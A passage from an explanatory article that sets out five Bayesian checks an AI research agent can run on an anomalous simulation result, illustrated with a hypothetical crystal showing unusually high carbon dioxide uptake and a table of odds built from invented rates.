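They then let models choose which experiment to see next. When asked directly, the models chose first experiments that removed at most 0.062 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The trained model did no better than the others at this, but a program that used its probabilities to calculate the expected gain from each experiment chose one that removed 0.155 bits. The same method should work for an anomaly, with the model estimating how likely each test result is under each explanation and a program calculating the expected gain from each test.

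### Five steps for an anomaly

Suppose a simulation screens thousands of porous crystals and finds one that holds twice as much carbon dioxide as any known material. The agent's own inputs and units are correct, and the result breaks no hard limit. The table starts from the same odds of 30 to 1 against a real effect and multiplies them by a factor for each of five tests. The rates used are invented.

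| Test | Passes if the effect is real | Passes if it is an error | Odds after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 50% | 16 to 1 against |
| Known cases | 90% | 30% | 5 to 1 against |
| Independent method | 90% | 1% | 17 to 1 in favour |
| Varied inputs | 80% | 20% | 68 to 1 in favour |
| A prediction that could fail | 80% | 5% | About 1,100 to 1 in favour |

1. Run controls, which are cases where the effect should be absent. If the agent switches off the attraction between the gas and the crystal, the extra uptake should disappear. If it remains, the program is producing it some other way. Controls come first because they are cheap and can end the investigation at once.

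2. Test known cases. The agent runs the same simulation on crystals with measured uptakes, choosing those most like the strange one. Microsoft's Discovery system did something similar when it ran its voltage predictor on the unmodified starting molecule. The agent should also search for existing reports of the crystal itself, including disordered versions, before it calls the material new.

3. Use an independent method. Another program that uses the same description of the forces between atoms could repeat the error, so the agent should choose one that calculates those forces differently, or ask for a laboratory measurement. It should test the second method on known cases too, because a faulty check can hide a real effect, as the South Pole station did.

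4. Vary the inputs. Carbon dioxide sticks less well to a surface as the temperature rises, so the uptake should fall smoothly when the agent raises the temperature. It should barely change when the agent uses a larger simulated piece of crystal or a different random start. A value that appears at only one setting, or depends on a tuned number such as α = 0.27, is probably an error.

5. Make a prediction that could fail. The agent states in advance what the explanation implies for a case that it has not examined. If the high uptake comes from one chemical group in the pores, a crystal without that group should hold much less. The agent writes down the expected value and the result that would refute it, and only then runs the test.

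The multiplication assumes that passing one test doesn't change how likely an error is to pass the next. But faults that survive the controls and the known cases are probably subtle. If 10% of them got past the independent method instead of 1%, the odds after that step would be only 1.7 to 1 in favour, and the agent would need the last two steps much more.

Running the quick tests first also limits the cost, since a reading has to pass them before anyone pays for a laboratory measurement. If an agent runs out of tests before the question is settled, it should report the reading, the current odds that it is real, and the tests it passed, because another group may already have the measurement that would settle it.
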